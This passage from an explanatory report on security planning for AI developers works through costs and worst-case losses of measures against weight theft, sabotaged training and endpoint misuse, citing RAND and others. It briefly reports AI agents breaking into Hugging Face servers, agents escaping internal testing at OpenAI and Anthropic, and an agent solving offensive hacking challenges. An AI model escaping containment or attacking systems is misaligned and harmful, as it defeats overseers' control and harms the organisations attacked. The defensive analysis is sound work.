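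Tests can replace some of this judgment. RAND gave hacking challenges to people with AI assistance and found that the AI gave no statistically significant benefit. Researchers later gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the agent solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. An OC1 attacker, an amateur with a $1,000 budget, could pay for the set 50 times. Hacking challenges always have a solution and no active defender, so these results can't be used as the chance of success on a real route, but they are good evidence that the 2024 scores for OC1 and OC2 are out of date.

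A developer's own red team can estimate the chance of theft through a route, but it needs many attempts. In the example, hardening the inference servers lowers the chance of theft there from 25 to 5 percent. If testers fail ten times out of ten, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the chance is below 26 percent, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. That is no better than the 25 percent it assumed before the hardening. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 5 percent takes 59 failures in a row. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes both automated and manual attempts to extract the weights, and automation could supply that many attempts, though the developer would learn little more from 59 runs of the same script than from one.

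Real incidents are most useful for estimating how much an attacker can reach after getting in. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to International Business Times. Incidents are much less useful for estimating the chance of success, because failed attempts rarely become public and it is unclear how to count attempts. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which an analyst could record as one successful attempt or as 700 attempts, a few of which succeeded.

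Incidents can also reveal a route missing from the model. The worked example has no route for AI agents that escape from internal testing, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an escape had an expected loss of $18 million and none of the four measures affected it. Then A+B and A+B+D would both have a worst-case loss of $18 million, and the fifth unit would be better spent on isolating the tests. Adding a missing route can change the plan more than improving the estimates for routes already included.

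### Measures that fail together

The example assumes that measures fail independently, so it has the same weakness as the attack graphs. Suppose one attacker in ten has an administrator account that switches off both kinds of hardening. The expected loss on R1 under A+B+D is then

30 × (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1) = 12

The worst-case loss rises from 10 to 12, the same as with A+B alone, so endpoint monitoring no longer reduces it.

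The outbound cap becomes a better choice if it doesn't depend on the same accounts. With 6 units and fully independent measures, A+B+D and A+C+D both had a worst-case loss of 10. If the cap keeps working against an attacker with an administrator account, A+C+D stays at 10 while A+B+D rises to 12.

This is a reason to put the limit in hardware, as SL4 requires. At that level, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points and calls for specialized hardware on every outside connection to the stored weights. A cap that administrators can change in settings might be cheaper, but the same stolen account could remove it.

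RAND's requirement for independent layers of security follows the same logic. A developer can check whether its layers are independent by listing what each one relies on, such as an account, a supplier, a piece of software or an employee. Two measures that rely on the same thing should count as one against any attacker who can compromise it. The developer can test this in the model by adding a type of attacker who already has the account, as above, and checking whether the recommended plan changes.

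### Losses that fall on outsiders

So far the example counts only what the developer loses. The table adds invented losses for outsiders.

| Successful attack | Developer's loss ($ million) | Outsiders' loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sabotaged training run | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Misuse through the endpoint | 15 | 60 | 75 |

Without protection, the total expected losses are 60 on R1, 50 on R2, 30 on R3 and 60 on R4. Misuse causes the smallest expected loss to the developer but is tied for the largest total loss.

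| Budget | Best plan for the developer | Worst-case total loss under it ($ million) | Best plan when everyone's losses count | Worst-case total loss under it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | 60 | A+D | 50 |
| 4 | A+B | 60 | C+D | 30 |
| 5 | A+B+D | 20 | A+B+D | 20 |

With 4 units, choosing C+D would halve the worst-case total loss. But it would raise the developer's own worst-case loss from $12 million to $20 million, so a self-interested developer would not choose it.

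With 5 units, the same plan is best for both, so the remaining conflict is over whether to buy the fifth unit. Suppose a unit costs $3 million and the developer expects one attack. With 4 units, it would spend $12 million on A+B and expect to lose $12 million, a total of $24 million. Adding endpoint monitoring would raise spending to $15 million and reduce the expected loss to $10 million, a total of $25 million. The developer would therefore stop at 4 units, which would save it $1 million but leave a worst-case total loss of $60 million instead of $20 million.

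Making the developer pay a small share of outsiders' losses would be enough to justify the fifth unit. If that share is f, the unit saves the developer 2 + 38f million dollars, which exceeds its $3 million cost when f is above 1/38, or about 2.6 percent. The threshold is this low partly because the unit already saves the developer $2 million without any such payment. For a more expensive measure, the developer would have to bear a much larger share.

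Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries that have faced the same problem, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, so they used rewards and penalties to change companies' incentives. The researchers describe four options for AI, which would affect the example in different ways.

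| Option | How it would change the developer's calculation |
|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Penalties or suspension make weak protection more expensive |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Losing federal business becomes a cost, but only for companies that want that business |
| Certification by an industry body | Losing the certificate damages a company's reputation |
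| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Losses stay the same, but shared intelligence could improve the estimates |

Mitch and colleagues expect the enforced standards to provide the most security and impose the largest burden on industry. They also warn that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep out small firms.

A rule also has to require the right measure. If a regulator required endpoint monitoring, the cheapest option for the developer in the example would be A+B+D, which is also the best plan for everyone. If it required the outbound cap and the developer had 5 units, the best remaining choice would be C+D, and the worst-case total loss would be 30 instead of 20. A rule that set a maximum loss and let the developer choose the measures would avoid this mistake, but an inspector would then have to check the developer's estimates instead of its equipment.

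### Measures that take years

The example assumes that every measure is available at once, but many of the strongest take far longer to put in place. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the isolated and physically hardened facilities of the highest insight security level need specialized construction, accreditation and possibly government help, all of which can take years. They say a developer that may need stronger protection should prepare early on physical infrastructure, staff screening and monitoring, and supplier checks.

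This complicates RAND's general advice to finish one security level before paying for the next. RAND makes an exception for a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years. Such a developer should start on the slow measures from the higher levels while it completes the lower ones.

A simple calculation shows when an early start is worthwhile. Suppose an isolated network costs $9 million and takes three years to build. Against a capable state, it would cut the worst-case loss from $60 million a year to $10 million. There is a probability h that such a state will turn its attention to the developer in three years' time. A developer that starts now pays $9 million whatever happens. One that waits pays only if the state arrives, but it then spends three years exposed, at an extra cost of $150 million. Starting now is better if

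9 < h × (9 + 150)

which means if h is above about 6 percent.

A cheaper first step lowers the threshold. If $1 million of planning and site preparation would shorten a later build by one year, it would save $50 million should the state arrive, so it is worth buying if h is above 2 percent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation because it keeps the option open while the need is still uncertain. The developer also doesn't have to settle on a value of h first, since people who put it at 3 percent and at 30 percent should both support the planning.

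Long construction times also let the attacker choose when to strike. Someone who learns that an isolated network will open in three years has a reason to try to steal the weights before then, which could make the construction period more dangerous than the years before it. The developer could hide the schedule, though a large construction project is hard to hide from a state. If it can't, it should choose temporary protections against an attacker trying to act before the network opens. In the worked example, those would be the measures that reduce theft, even at a budget where preventing sabotage or misuse would normally come first.
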